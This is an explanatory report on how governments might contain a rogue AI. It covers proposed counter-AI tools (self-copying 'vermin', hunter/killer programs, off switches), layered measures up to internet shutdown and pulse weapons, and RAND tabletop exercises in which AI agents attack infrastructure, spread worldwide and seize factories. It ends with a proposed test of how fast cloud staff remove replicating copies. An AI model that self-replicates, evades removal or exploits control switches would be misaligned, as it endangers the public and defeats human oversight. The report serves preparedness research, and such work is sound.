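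Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could be sent against a rogue system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue copies and delete them. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers and able to adapt as the rogue AI fought back.

People would also have to keep control of these tools. A built-in off switch would let them shut a hunter down after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it. Tight restrictions could make a hunter too weak to win, although it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but highly speculative.

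In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch, but Welchia's own traffic overloaded many networks. An AI that changed strangers' computers without permission could do more damage than Welchia did, and other governments might treat its actions as an attack.

Vermeer suggests that officials might use the measures in layers, starting with AI tools, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only if everything else fails. The order matters because AI tools need working networks to reach the copies. Gruetzemacher would use such tools later, to remove copies after containment, because the tools can't cut off power or connections as quickly as people can. Both papers emphasize preparation over any of these measures, which is reasonable because each measure would work only under many conditions.

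### What officials did in exercises

RAND has used a series of tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss an imaginary crisis, to test how people might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to advise the president.

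In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack without human control. The agents had spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had done it. They couldn't easily do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

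Once they knew an AI was responsible, players in all four runs wanted to attack it, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but had no list of which infrastructure to disconnect first and no reliable way to reach the companies that ran it. They lacked experts who could quickly analyse the AI, backup systems for services such as finance and food, and a channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. In one run, players realised that the AI might have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate a response.

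Players in two runs also discussed what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. Another developer then released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

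Officials could pressure FlowGPT's developer, although that meant admitting that their government had backed a dangerous product. They had no such leverage over the open model. Their proposals for protecting infrastructure included restricting access to the AI and staging simulated attacks on critical systems. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

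The European officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold. China's guidelines at least give officials a scale for grading an incident. The European officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk, and didn't know how exposed their infrastructure was. They found specific advice to the organisations most at risk more useful than broad public warnings. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, so the officials wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

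Exercises like these are useful for revealing missing plans, phone numbers and legal powers. When players in three countries all lack an independent way to assess a model, their governments have a specific gap to fix. The exercises also help governments discover the conflict between confronting China and asking for its help before they have to choose in a real emergency.

An exercise can't show how likely its scenario is or whether a response would work. Many players in the American runs thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI, but the designers had decided in advance how far it had spread. The players also knew that nobody would die if they chose badly, and current or former government staff filled only 17 of the 50 places in the four runs. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

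Governments could measure the removal rate directly. With permission from cloud companies in several countries, a team could start copies of a harmless program on 200 rented machines without telling the companies' security staff where they were. The team would then record how long the staff took to find and stop half of the copies. Three weeks would be much too slow to contain copies that double every five days.
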